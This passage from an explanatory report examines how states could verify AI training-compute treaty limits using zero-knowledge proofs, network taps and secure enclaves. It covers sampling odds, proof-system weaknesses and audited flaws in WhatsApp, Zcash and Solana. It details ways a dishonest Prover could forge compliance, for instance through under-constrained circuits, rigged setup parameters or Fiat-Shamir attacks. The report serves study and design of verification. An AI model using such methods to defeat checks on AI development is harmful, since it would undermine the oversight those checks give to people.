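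The design does better at hiding the model's architecture. Baker and colleagues listed exposure of the architecture as a drawback of zero-knowledge proofs, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. In this design, the checking program is public but reads the specification as a private input, so the Verifier sees only the specification's hash. The Verifier could still learn the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that under the rules they have in mind, developers already disclose both, but a state with a military model would not have done so.

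### Two kinds of network tap

To guard against a record of a run that never took place, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues offer two kinds of network tap.

The stronger kind is a device that the Verifier owns and installs on the links between servers. It copies and hashes the traffic, so its evidence depends on the physical device and not on the Prover's equipment. It would need to keep up with links that carry at least 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Commercial taps exist, but building an openly designed one that hashes at this speed and has formally verified circuits and tamper-evident packaging is still an open problem.

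The weaker kind uses a "smart" network card already in the server. The card hashes the traffic and signs the result, much as an enclave signs an attestation. Using it would be quicker to deploy, but the Verifier would again have to trust the card's manufacturer and its software. Speed is a problem here too, because Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can hash only about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link can carry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see these cards as a temporary measure for early adopters and want physical taps everywhere in the long run.

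Either kind of tap has to match the traffic with the calculations. This is difficult because Nvidia's communication software cuts the data into pieces, in a layout that changes with the settings. Some of the traffic is also partial sums that do not correspond to any one set of results in the Prover's record. Nobody has settled on a solution, but the proposal suggests a modified version of the software with a fixed format, an extra layer that rewrites the traffic before hashing, or a special mode supplied by Nvidia.

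Baker and colleagues add that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the tap has the key. This requirement conflicts with the encryption in confidential computing. In the kind of training Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with, servers send each other pieces of the model's weights. A Verifier's tap would capture those weights, so the Prover would need very good reason to believe that only hashes could leave the device.

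Neither kind of tap captures the traffic between GPUs in the same server. This may not matter much for a cap of 10^26 operations, because a single server with eight H100s would need almost 400 years to reach it. But the same server would reach the stricter threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in four years.

### What a sample can miss

The figure of 4,605 comes from a short calculation. Suppose 1% of the numbers in a set of results are false. A randomly chosen number is then genuine with probability 0.99, and the chance that all 4,605 are genuine is

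0.99^4605 ≈ 10^-20.

If a fraction f of the numbers is false, k samples miss them all with probability (1 − f)^k. For a given k, the chance of catching a false number falls quickly as f gets smaller. The table is for an assumed matrix with 33.5 million entries.

| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them | Samples needed to reduce that chance to 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
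| 1% | 10^-20 | 4,605 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | about 460,000 |
| A single entry | 99.99% | practically all |

The work of proving grows in proportion to the number of samples, so guarding against deviations a tenth as large takes about ten times as much work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe 1% as a choice of setting and leave open how small a deviation could still help someone cheat.

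The same formula applies to the choice of steps, but the chance of detection is lower. If 1% of steps are false and the Verifier samples 1,000, it misses them all with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the sample has a 1% chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their scheme "detection-grade". In the terms used for covert adversaries, it deters widespread cheating but can't rule out a single false step.

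The low cost and the good odds of detection also come from different plans. Proving 1,000 steps in full at $14,000 each would cost $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training budget. The plan that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call realistic costs about $326,000, but it includes only ten full steps, along with 10,000 checks of single operations and 600 checks of one or a few layers. If a Prover falsified one of the roughly 2,600 matrix multiplications in a step, and did this in 1% of the steps, the cheaper plan would catch the Prover about one time in six, by the same arithmetic.

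A Prover could not break a compute cap by cheating on so small a scale. To exceed 10^26 operations while declaring 3.8×10^25, it would have to hide more than 60% of the work, and each way of doing that leaves a large trace.

- If the model is wider than declared, its weights form a Merkle tree of a different shape, and the first weight that the Verifier asks to see will not fit the specification.
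- If it has extra layers, the backward pass gives results that the declared design could not have produced. The amount of network traffic is wrong as well.
- If the Prover trains on 2.63 times the declared data, about 62% of the steps use text that is not in the committed dataset. Five random checks would find at least one such step 99% of the time.
- If the Prover runs extra steps, the tap records more rounds of communication than the published chain has links.

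Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks cost $15,000 to $25,000. A Prover who declares a total just below the cap and goes slightly over is harder to catch. Detecting 10% extra data with 99% confidence takes 49 checks, which is still affordable. The Verifier has less to look for under other rules. A ban on certain training data, for example, might be broken with a tiny share of the dataset, so the Verifier would have to sample much more heavily.

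This works only if the Prover can reproduce whichever step the seed selects. The cost estimate covers storing the weights from the latest 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. Storing the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. In a 70-day run, 100 steps would take about 100 minutes, so if the Verifier waited until the end to reveal the seed, the Prover would already have deleted almost all the weights.

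The Prover could instead save the weights occasionally and repeat the training from the nearest saved copy. Or the two sides could hold a separate draw for each short stretch of training, and the Prover would have to submit the proofs before deleting the data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe both options, but they calculated the odds for a single draw at the end and say separate draws would need a new analysis.

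### Why the same sum can have two answers

Repeating a training step is useful only if it gives exactly the same numbers. If even one bit differs, the hashes won't match and an honest Prover fails the check.

AI chips do not guarantee that repeating a computation will give exactly the same result, because rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, so two runs of the same training can differ even if nobody cheated. The difference then carries into every later training step.

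The proposal also checks individual entries because of rounding. With whole numbers, Freivalds' algorithm is a much faster way to check that a matrix C is the product of A and B. The Verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two almost always differ. With floating-point numbers they can differ even when C is right, because the two calculations round at different points. Sumcheck has the same problem, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think an error-tolerant version could eventually cut the main overhead of their proofs by a factor of ten to a hundred.

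For now, the Prover has to make its chips add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama on eight H100s.

| Length of each text | Normal step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

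Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. The slowdown grows with the length of the text, so it would probably exceed 8.2% when training on longer texts.

The measurements also leave out a technique common in large runs, in which the GPUs in a server split each matrix multiplication among themselves and add up the parts. At normal speed, Nvidia's software does not always produce the same result when it does this with large amounts of data. The settings that make the results repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that the chips could hide most of the delay by calculating while they wait, and that custom software could remove the rest, but they have not tested either on a full training run.

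Even a fixed order doesn't prevent hardware faults. Large data centres see about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 steps that an honest Prover could not reproduce. A cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as such faults, and no established test can tell them apart.

### Measurements and projections

The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic is the best-supported figure in the proposal. Most of the others are estimates for a system that nobody has built.

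| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% of training | Measured on a much smaller model |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% of training | Projected for improved software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Total added to training | about 2–10% | Projected |
| Producing the sampled proofs | 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Projected for the cheaper plan |
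| Equations per multiplication and addition | about 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million equations a second per GPU | Assumed from general benchmarks, and possibly optimistic |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Projected |

Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more easily than one of 20%. The projected total falls between the two, and a state that wanted the treaty could probably accept it. If the estimated overhead of the proofs is off by a factor of two or three, the total will hardly change, because the proofs are a small part of it. A greater risk is that some part of the design does not work.

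Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest. VeriLoRA proved backward passes, but with whole-number approximations and only a small set of trainable weights. No one has proved a full backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, even for a language model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the one in the example. If that turns out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design. The other two urgent problems are making repeatable attention faster and setting a fixed format for network traffic. Each type of AI chip also adds numbers in its own way, so each currently needs its own hand-built checking circuit.

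The design also covers only some of the ways developers now train models. It assumes a dense model, like the one in the example, which uses all its weights for every token. Many of the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts. The Prover would have to commit to those choices too, and prove that the model made them correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the Prover cannot commit to the training data before the run starts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as mathematics and coding. They also leave training spread over several data centres for later.

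Their 36 months would end in mid-2029, several years before they expect purpose-built verification chips to be ready. Cankaya is less willing to rely on the cryptography. His design also draws random samples from records that the Prover has committed to, but it would re-run them on isolated machines by default. Zero-knowledge proofs are a "tentative plan B" in case they mature and become the better choice.

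Work on the problem is at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers that May, lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research but describes proving which model is running as feasible with current methods. One of the three people behind the June proposal has since sought about $8,000 a month to continue the theoretical work, according to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). If the project fails, the applicant gives the most likely reason as every protocol being either too expensive or open to attack.

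## What a cryptographic proof still asks both sides to trust

If engineers solved all 13 open problems and wrote the proving and checking software without error, the Verifier could check a proof of training on its own computers, whatever hardware the Prover had used. Even then, the proof would depend on where its random numbers and inputs came from, and on what its formula means. Developers nonetheless often call such systems "trustless", as Electric Coin Co., the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, did in *NU5 activates on mainnet*.

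The sumcheck example shows why a proof system has to keep the Verifier's random numbers secret until the Prover has committed to its answers. A Prover that claimed a total of 31 instead of 30 failed because it could not predict which row the Verifier would pick. If it had known that the Verifier would pick row 3, it could have sent the false formula 1 + 23X + 6X². Rows 0 and 1 of this formula give 1 and 30, which add up to 31, and row 3 gives 124, the same as the true formula. Every later answer could then be honest, and the Verifier would accept the wrong total.

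### Secrets that somebody has to destroy

Some proof systems fix the test point once, before anyone makes a proof, and hide it in a set of public parameters. The Prover can calculate with the hidden point but can't read it. The best known of these systems, Groth16, produces proofs of only 128 bytes. But anyone who learns the secret numbers behind the parameters can forge a proof of any statement, and the forgery looks genuine.

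Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private, depended on parameters generated from a secret when it launched in 2016. Its developers called the secret "toxic waste" because anyone who held it could have created unlimited counterfeit money. Electric Coin Co.'s *The Design of the Ceremony* explains how six people produced the parameters together so that nobody ever held the whole secret.

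A much simplified version starts from the public number 5 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The first participant has the secret number 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The second has the secret number 4 and publishes the remainder of 10⁴, which is 18. This is also the remainder of 5¹², so the hidden number is 12, which neither participant has seen. With numbers of realistic size, working back from the final published number to the hidden one is thought to be infeasible, so an attacker would need both secrets and could not recover the hidden number if either participant had destroyed theirs.

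The six worked in different places, on newly bought computers whose wireless hardware they had removed. They moved messages to and from these machines on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record. One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, did his part in a car driving through remote British Columbia.

Todd later dismissed the exercise in *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, objecting that the six participants were not independent because they all ran the same software. It included hundreds of megabytes of ready-made programs that nobody could realistically examine, and a compiler released the day before. Tampering with that software could have exposed all six secrets. Electric Coin Co. also conceded that it could not prove to outsiders that the participants had not colluded.

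A larger second ceremony ended in 2018. Nearly 200 people contributed to it or to its preparation, according to Electric Coin Co.'s *Completion of the Sapling MPC*. According to the company's *Reinforcing the Security of the Sapling MPC*, an outside researcher confirmed that an attacker who controls all but one of the participants in each round gains no advantage.

Two rival states are in a better position than Zcash's users, who had to believe at least one stranger was honest. Suppose the United States and China each contribute a secret, using machines they bought themselves and software they wrote themselves from a shared specification. When China is the Prover, American inspectors know that China lacks the American secret, so they don't need to trust anything China did. When the United States is the Prover, China's secret protects China in the same way. Other countries would have to either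 contribute secrets of their own or believe that the two had not colluded.

Each side would still have to destroy its secret promptly, since a spy who stole it could let the other side forge verdicts for years. Groth16 also needs a new second phase of the ceremony for every circuit, so the two states would have to repeat that phase whenever they changed the rule. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two blockchain services that skipped it. Skipping it left two parameters at the same default value, which let anyone forge proofs. An attacker emptied one service of about $5,000, and friendly hackers rescued about $1.4 million from the other.

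Rigged parameters can also expose the Prover's secrets. In one scheme for selling Sudoku solutions, the buyer generated the parameters, and a dishonest buyer could learn something about the solution from the seller's proof before paying. *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* shows how to protect the Prover in Groth's system with minimal changes. The Verifier has no equivalent protection, because a 2016 result cited in the same paper shows that a non-interactive proof of this kind cannot be zero-knowledge and also remain sound when a dishonest party has chosen the parameters. A Verifier should therefore refuse parameters that it did not help to make.

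The simplest solution is to use a system with no secret setup. Pruden and Matlala (2021) name two families, STARKs and Bulletproofs, and Zcash switched to a third system, Halo, in May 2022. Proofs from such systems are usually larger, as with FlashProve. Larger proofs are less of a problem for a treaty inspector than for a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every proof.

Even then, the Verifier has to examine the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build their training proofs from STARKs but mention an optional outer layer based on Groth's system, which would require a ceremony again. Hash-based systems also have their own weakness, because designers have often relied on unproved conjectures about error-correcting codes to decide how many random checks a proof needs. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, report that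 some of these systems give less protection than their designers assumed. More checks can restore the lost protection, but they make the proof longer.

### Questions from a hash function

Most machine-learning proofs replace the live questioner with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. *zkComposer* (2026) calls live questioning impractical in typical uses, and a company with many customers could hardly hold a separate session with each. With this method, the Prover in the sumcheck example would hash its commitments, the claimed total and its first formula, and convert the result into a row number. It would answer for that row, add the answer to the record and hash again to get the next question. Anyone can later repeat the hashes and confirm that the Prover answered the right questions.

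To use the false formula above, the Prover would need the hash to pick row 3. Changing the formula changes the hash, so the Prover can only try one formula after another. With the 2^124 possible values in Solberg's system, this has almost no chance of working. But with far fewer possibilities, unlimited private attempts can succeed. A cheat has a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds of the square-root game against a live questioner, who would notice the first failure. If a hash chose the questions, a computer could make a million attempts in private and submit the one that worked.

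Random sampling of a training run has the same weakness. If the Prover could choose the sample by hashing its own record, it could keep changing one random number in the record and hashing again until the sample contained no false steps. With 1% of steps false and 1,000 sampled, this would take about 23,000 attempts on average. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by having the Verifier supply the secret seed for the sampling, but the individual proofs inside their scheme still use Fiat and Shamir's method.

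The hash must also cover everything the Prover has declared. *VRMaaS* (2026), which describes a prototype for proving the scores that guide a language model's training, warns that if the hash leaves out any part, a dishonest Prover can choose that part after seeing the question.

In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the method secure if the hash function behaves like a source of perfect randomness. Real hash functions are fixed procedures, and in the early 2000s researchers designed artificial protocols that failed with every one of them. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed the same kind of failure in a type of proof system already in commercial use. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes their attack.

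The attack targets a system that uses GKR, a protocol that works back through a calculation layer by layer, much as inference proofs do. It relies on a program that can calculate the hash function itself, and so can work out which questions the Prover will face and arrange to pass them. An attacker can hide this program inside one for any other task. The combined program gives the same results as the original, but a cheating Prover can use it to produce an accepted proof that the program gave a different result.

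The company Polyhedra quickly patched its product with a change that the three researchers had suggested, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another. Both changes require the program to be less complex than the hash function, which makes it too simple to contain the attack, but some applications may not be able to meet that condition. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations to be proved. It also proves that calculating the first question from the finished equations, instead of from the program, restores the soundness of the underlying protocol.

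Experts disagree about how dangerous the 2025 attack is in practice. Yogev told Quanta Magazine that thieves could easily use it to steal money, while Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worried more about ordinary software bugs. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the conditions highly contrived and doubts that practical attacks will follow. A treaty Prover would struggle to slip such code into a checking program that both sides had studied. But the Prover may have more freedom where it alone chooses the model's design and keeps it secret, because the design determines much of the calculation.

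Two states can avoid the problem by asking the questions live. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves a protocol of this type sound when the questions are truly random, but does not cover the version that uses a hash. Unlike a company with thousands of customers, a Prover state has only one or a few Verifiers. Even if a proof took 10,000 rounds at a fifth of a second each, the session would last about half an hour.

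However, live questioning could let a dishonest Verifier extract secrets through its choice of questions. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that if Bob could ask for the square roots of numbers he chose, he could work out Alice's secret factors. The two sides can prevent this by choosing each question together.

1. The Verifier picks a random number and sends a commitment to it.
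2. The Prover sends its next formula and a random number of its own.
3. The Verifier opens its commitment, and the sum of the two numbers determines the question.

The Prover must fix its formula before it knows the question, and the Verifier can't tailor the question to the formula. A recording of the session would not convince a third country, which might suspect that the two sides had arranged the numbers beforehand. An ally that wanted assurance could add its own random number to each sum.

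### Numbers with no machine behind them

Whichever questions the two sides choose, the answers cover only the numbers the Prover committed to. A proof can therefore be valid even if the Prover invented the log.

The Zcash ceremony's organisers posted a chain of hashes of their messages on Twitter and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain. This is good evidence that the messages existed by a certain date, but it can't show that they came from the isolated computers used in the ceremony, or that those computers did what their owners thought.

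Something physical has to connect the numbers to the machines. If it is a network tap, as in the training proposal, an inspector still has to confirm that the tap is on the right cable and that no other cable bypasses it. Alternatively, a sensor could sign its readings, and the proof could confirm the signature. The proof would then be only as reliable as the sensor and its signing key, so the Verifier would again be trusting a device in the Prover's building.

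In the training proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also have the tap mix a secret key into each hash. They keep the key from the Verifier because a Verifier who knew it and could guess roughly what the traffic looked like might hash its guesses and look for a match. In the stronger version of their design, the Verifier owns the tap but must never learn the key inside it. The Prover may know the key, and if it could also tamper with the tap, it could produce hashes for traffic that never existed. The security analysis assumes that nobody compromises the tap and that the tap does not help the Prover cheat.

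A tap still requires less trust than a whole AI server. It only has to copy and hash data, so engineers from both sides have a better chance of understanding its design than that of an advanced AI chip.

### What the formula means

A treaty might limit training runs to 10^26 operations. The two sides have to turn that limit into a formula before anyone can prove compliance, and a small difference in wording can change whether a run complies.

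AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one instruction. Estimates of training compute usually count this as two operations. If the formula counted it as one, a run of 1.2×10^26 operations would count as about 6×10^25 and pass. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would add about a third to the work, taking the example run from 3.8×10^25 to about 5.1×10^25 operations. The treaty would have to specify whether repeated work counts, and how to treat abandoned runs and later fine-tuning.

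Other rules are harder to translate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that a public classifier flagged less than an agreed share of the training data. That proof would cover only the classifier's output. If the treaty banned data on making weapons, a Prover could break it by looking for harmful texts that the classifier missed and training on those, and the proof would still be sound.

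The two sides must also understand how much of the run a proof covers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues distinguish what their sampled proofs establish from the claim that the entire run followed the specification. A diplomat who read the verdict as "every step was correct" would overstate what the proof supports.

The Prover also has reason to read the formula closely, because zero knowledge protects only what the formula marks as private. In the formal version of the training protocol, the number of steps and the training schedule are public. A state that wanted to hide them would have to negotiate a different formula before the run began.

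### The same assumptions in an enclave

An enclave depends on similar assumptions. The last two are nearly identical, because a checking program inside an enclave can also receive invented records or apply a badly worded rule. The greatest difference is that two rivals can split the secret behind a proof system between them, or choose a system without one, while enclaves on today's chips require them to rely on keys that a manufacturer installed.

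| Assumption | For a proof | For an enclave | Who could exploit a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets stay safe | Nobody obtains every secret behind the parameters | Nobody copies or misuses the chip's signing key | Proof: a Prover with all the secrets. Enclave: the manufacturer, a government that can pressure it, or a Prover that extracts a key |
| Questions are unpredictable | The Prover can't predict the questions or keep trying for easier ones | The Prover can't reuse an old report or predict which parts of the training the enclave will repeat | The Prover, or a Verifier who picks live questions to extract secrets |
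| Inputs are real | The committed numbers came from the declared machines | The records came from the declared machines, unless all the training ran inside enclaves | The Prover, by inventing records, or a Verifier whose tap leaks the traffic |
| The rule is clear | The formula means what the treaty says | The checking program means what the treaty says | The Prover, through a loophole, or a Verifier who learns more than the Prover expected from the public part |

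## Errors in the checking program, a weakness both methods share

Two states can agree exactly on what a rule means and still write a program that applies it wrongly. An enclave would then sign the wrong verdict, and a proof system would produce a valid proof for it, because each guarantees only that a particular program ran on particular inputs. Researchers have found mistakes that have this effect in commercial products of both kinds, some in code that outside experts had already reviewed.

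### Settings that the chip did not measure

WhatsApp's private AI service summarises users' messages inside enclaves on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Meta had two security companies look for weaknesses before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group found 21 in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

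Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most important flaws. In one, WhatsApp's system read a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement, a set of hashes that the other side uses to check which software the enclave has loaded. An insider at Meta could have used that file to make the enclave load hostile code and copy every message, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation.

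A treaty program could easily acquire the same flaw. Suppose its engineers move the cap from the measured program to a settings file, so that the two sides can change the cap without studying the program again. If the Prover writes 10^27 in the file, a run of 1.2×10^26 operations gets the verdict "compliant", and the signature, measurement and Merkle root are all correct.

The measurement also left out the tables that list the machine's devices for the operating system. Whoever controlled the server could have listed fake devices and given them access to the enclave's protected memory. Under a treaty, the Prover controls the server, so it could have used that access to change the verdict.

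Two more flaws were in the way phones checked the attestation. The phones relied on the security version that AMD's built-in software reported for itself, instead of reading the version in AMD's signed certificate, so they could have accepted a compromised old version as a new one. The attestation also contained no fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely, on a server anywhere in the world.

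Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before the launch and partly fixed four. It did not fix eight minor ones and explained why for each. It now restricts what the settings file may contain and includes the device tables in the measured start-up. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as mistakes in building and deploying the system, not in the idea of an enclave, and expects other developers to repeat them.

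### A missing equation

Circuits can fail in a way that ordinary programs do not. An ordinary program calculates each intermediate value itself, but with a circuit, the Prover supplies those values and the equations only check them. If the designer forgets an equation, the Prover can supply a false value and still pass the check. Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained.

Suppose the Prover's four records, A, B, C and D, each show 3×10^25 operations. Counting in units of 10^25, the true total is 12 and the cap is 10. Other equations tie the records to the Merkle root and limit their size. The circuit keeps a running total, T, and calculates the unused part of the cap, S.

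1. T₁ = A
2. T₂ = T₁ + B
3. T₃ = T₂ + C
4. T₄ = T₃ + D
5. T₄ + S = 10, where S must appear in a table of the numbers from 0 to 10

With all five equations, T₄ has to be 12 and S has to be −2, which is not in the table, so the Prover can't make a proof. If equation 3 is missing, the Prover can write 1 for T₃, which makes T₄ equal to 4 and S equal to 6. Every remaining equation then holds, and the Verifier accepts a valid proof that the run stayed under the cap.

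Leaving out the table would cause the same problem, because the numbers wrap round at a prime p. The Prover could set S to p − 2, and 12 + (p − 2) = p + 10, which wraps round to 10.

Ordinary testing would not find the missing equation. The Prover's standard software still calculates T₃ correctly, so the faulty circuit accepts every compliant log in the test set and rejects every log over the limit. Only a tester who enters a false T₃ will see the problem. Trail of Bits recommends the same approach, which it calls negative testing, for enclaves, and thinks it would have caught many of WhatsApp's flaws.

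Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic survey of such errors, *SoK*. They collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, which are short proofs that can be checked without questioning the prover. The reports dated from 2018 to 2024 and came from 107 audits, 16 public disclosures and several projects' bug trackers. They list under-constrained circuits, ordinary programming errors and mistakes in the proof systems themselves among the most pressing problems.

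They blame much of this on the tools. Developers have to write both the calculation and the equations that check it, often in languages without basic features such as data types. Even checking that X is not zero takes a workaround. The Prover supplies a second number, H, and the circuit checks that X × H = 1, which is impossible if X is zero. If a developer calculates H but forgets the check, the circuit still works for honest users, but a dishonest Prover can get away with an X of zero.

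### Forgeries that leave no trace

Zcash has had two serious flaws. The first was in the procedure for its 2016 ceremony. The six participants took great care over their computers, but Sophos (2019) reported that the algorithm they followed was wrong. It produced extra numbers that let a cheat turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, according to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019). Ariel Gabizon, a Zcash employee, discovered this in March 2018. CyberScoop reported that only four people at Zcash knew until an upgrade fixed the flaw that October. The company announced it in February 2019.

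The second flaw came with the May 2022 switch to a proof system that needs no ceremony. It was in the circuit for Orchard, a pool of coins whose owners and amounts are hidden. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) traces it to one missing equation. A multiplication used the same starting value in many steps. The circuit checked that the steps all used the same value, but not that it was the right one. A cheat could therefore have spent the same coins repeatedly. BlockSec notes that several audits had missed the error.

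Solana, another blockchain, offers confidential transfers that hide the amounts. The program that checks the proofs for these transfers had two flaws in 2025, both of the kind that *VRMaaS* warns about, in which the hash that generates the questions leaves out part of what the Prover has declared. Either flaw would have let an attacker forge proofs and create tokens. The developers had not expected trouble, because the program inherited its logic from an audited predecessor, as *SIMD-0153* explains. The new program had also been audited, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* on the first flaw. Fixing the second flaw took one line of code, but Solana kept confidential transfers switched off for a year while reviewers checked the rest of the code.

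| Flaw | In use from | Found | Closed | Past abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash, ceremony | October 2016 | 1 March 2018 | 28 October 2018 | Fakes could have gone undetected |
| Zcash, Orchard | 31 May 2022 | 29 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Fakes inside the pool would look genuine |
| Solana, first | After June 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 18 April 2025 | None known |
| Solana, second | After June 2024 | 10 June 2025 | 11 June 2025 | None known, and key holders could have detected it |

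The last column depends on who can read the secret data. In Orchard, cheating required only false private values, which a zero-knowledge proof hides, so a forged payment looks like an honest one. On Solana, the recipient and an authority chosen by the token's issuer can decrypt the amounts. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* concludes that they could have detected any abuse of the second flaw. Hardly anyone was using the feature, according to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025).

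Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, consider it unlikely that anyone exploited the Orchard flaw, partly because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years. They accept that cryptography alone can't settle the question. Their reasoning would reassure a treaty Verifier less, because the state it suspects may employ excellent cryptographers and would have no reason to report what they found.

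Zcash had a second safeguard, the turnstile, which publicly counts the coins that enter and leave each pool and stops more from leaving than went in. According to OSV, it protected the total supply, though someone with fake coins could still have cheated the pool's honest users. A treaty could have a similar backstop. The 16,384 chips in the example need about 71 days at full speed to reach the cap. If the Verifier has independent evidence that they ran for no more than 70 days, they can't have exceeded the cap, even if the circuit is broken. This wouldn't help with a rule about training data, which has no such physical limit.

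Once the two states have corrected the program, the Verifier can also demand a new verdict on the same records. Zcash had no such remedy because anyone who cheated would have been anonymous, whereas a treaty Prover is known and has already handed over the Merkle root of its log. This remedy works with either an enclave or a proof, provided the treaty obliges the Prover to keep the records. Keeping them is easy for the four-record log but may not be for a proof of training, because the saved weights from every step would fill 81 petabytes.

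### Two programs from one specification

To catch mistakes, each side could write its own checking program from a shared specification. The Prover would run both on the same records, and the Verifier would accept only if both returned "compliant". With proofs, each side needs to write its own circuit, and the Prover has to make two proofs. Writing separate software to read the proofs isn't enough, because two correct programs will both accept a false total from the same under-constrained circuit. The extra cost is negligible for four records, but a second proof would roughly double the cost of the sampled training proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues priced at about $326,000.

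The Prover would have to study the Verifier's version with particular care, since a rival might have designed it to leak secrets through its output. If one program accepted a log and the other rejected it, the two sides would also have to work out which program was wrong without revealing the log's contents.

Separate teams can also make the same mistake. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute a vulnerability known as Frozen Heart to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the affected proof systems. If a treaty's specification omitted a necessary check, the American and Chinese teams might both leave it out.

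### Small programs on large foundations

The program that adds up four numbers is short enough for both sides to read line by line. But the WhatsApp flaws described above were all in the software that started the enclave and checked its attestations, not in the AI program itself. A short treaty program would need similar software, so its designers would have to keep that small as well.

With proofs, designers can write a circuit by hand or use a zkVM. Chaliasos and colleagues judge that writing circuits directly is more error-prone but can be more efficient. With a zkVM, a developer writes the rule in an ordinary language such as Rust, and one general circuit checks that a simulated processor ran it correctly. Developers don't have to write new equations for each rule, but one missing equation in the zkVM can undermine every program that runs on it.

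Researchers were still finding such errors in late 2026. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes a tool that generates pairs of programs that should give the same result, merges them into one program with a known output, and injects faults while the zkVM runs it. The tool found 11 bugs in three of the six zkVMs tested. One bug earned a $50,000 reward, although the product had already passed audits. In November 2026, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* introduced a newer tool that found another 14 ways to make zkVMs accept false results. The zkVMs' developers confirmed and patched them all.

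A zkVM adds a compiler to the trusted computing base too. The compiler translates the Rust program into processor instructions, and the proof covers only those instructions. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines the risk that the compiler mistranslates the program, in which case a valid proof certifies instructions that behave differently from the Rust code. The training protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is exposed to both kinds of error because it runs its public checking program in a zkVM.

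Both sides must also confirm that the program they studied is the one that ran. If the program's build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. The Verifier could then compile the code on its own computers and compare the hash with the enclave's measurement. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds, but that making them fully reproducible remained difficult.

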